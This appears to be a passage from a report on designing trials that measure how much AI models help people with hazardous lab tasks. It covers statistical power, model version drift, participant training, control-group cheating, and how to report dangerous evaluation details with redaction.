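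Recording how long people take helps for a similar reason, because a pass mark treats someone who finishes on the second day the same as someone who finishes on the last. In the Active Site trial, the evidence for a six-day reduction in the time taken to grow cells (P = 0.02) was stronger than the evidence for a difference in success rates among the same people (P = 0.059). The table's figure for hours assumes that people's times typically differ from the average by 16 hours.

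But timing doesn't reduce the number of participants needed when hardly anyone completes the task. To detect a doubling of the rate at which people finish, a trial needs about 65 finishers across both groups. That takes about 35 people per group if nearly everyone finishes, but about 330 per group if only one in ten does, which is no fewer than a simple count of successes would require. The researchers should therefore time a stage that most people reach, such as the workable plan. They should still report the final outcome, because an early lead may disappear later, as it did when the Active Site participants joined DNA.

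Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this approach. After trying out their own laboratory trial, they concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They argue that regulators don't face a yes-or-no decision, so researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Description is certainly the best use of ten participants. But companies do make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and watching a few people closely can't establish whether the six hours came from the collection or from luck. A small descriptive study is still a good pilot for a large trial.

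### Models that change and people who need practice

A trial that lasts months may test more than one model. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had seen a public model begin to refuse more requests while a study was being planned, although the model's name had not changed. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through, and 11% of participants used it.

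The best solution is for the developer to guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of the trial, or for the researchers to run an open model themselves. Running all the groups at the same time also helps, because any change to the model then affects both model groups equally. A fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Participants' skill with models also changes over time. An interviewee from an AI company expected little benefit for someone who had never used such a tool, and possibly much more for the same person six months later. The woad trial should train everyone before assigning them to groups, as the Active Site team did, and include practice in questioning a collection, because one vague question about 200 documents doesn't test how well the model reads them. Researchers could also measure each person's skill beforehand and balance the groups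 on it. If the trial is meant to predict misuse in two years' time, its participants should be as practised as people will be then, though nobody knows exactly how to arrange that.

Keeping control groups from using AI is hard. The Active Site team blocked it on both the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using it occasionally. Some interviewees suggested letting participants admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. This removed the motive to cheat, but also some of the motive to try as hard as a real attacker would.

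### Harmless substitutes and hazardous tests

The woad result may not carry over to a weapons literature that is sparser or more secretive. Researchers with authorised access could reduce this problem by reporting only how many documents in a sensitive literature contain the essential facts, how often the documents contradict one another, and how many details are missing. Others could then look for a harmless craft with a similar profile. Even a good match covers only one route to one goal, and an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no benefit on a single pathway doesn't rule out a benefit on the others.

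Testing on the dangerous subject itself would be more realistic, but a detailed test can spread the knowledge it is meant to protect. A marking scheme that lists every essential condition with its correct value is already a condensed procedure. The expert review would be worse, because writing one means bringing together findings that a novice can't use while they are scattered across the literature. For a dangerous subject, the group given the review should be tested only in a secure government setting, if at all.

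*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lets developers black out most of a sample question when they publish results, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Developers can also withhold other hazardous details without penalty if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then issues a statement about them. Some of Paskov's interviewees similarly favoured giving different audiences different amounts of detail.

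Developers often keep more secret than the hazard requires. One interviewee complained that their reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Reporting group sizes, time limits, and whether the model had documents to read would help outsiders judge a result and would rarely help an attacker.
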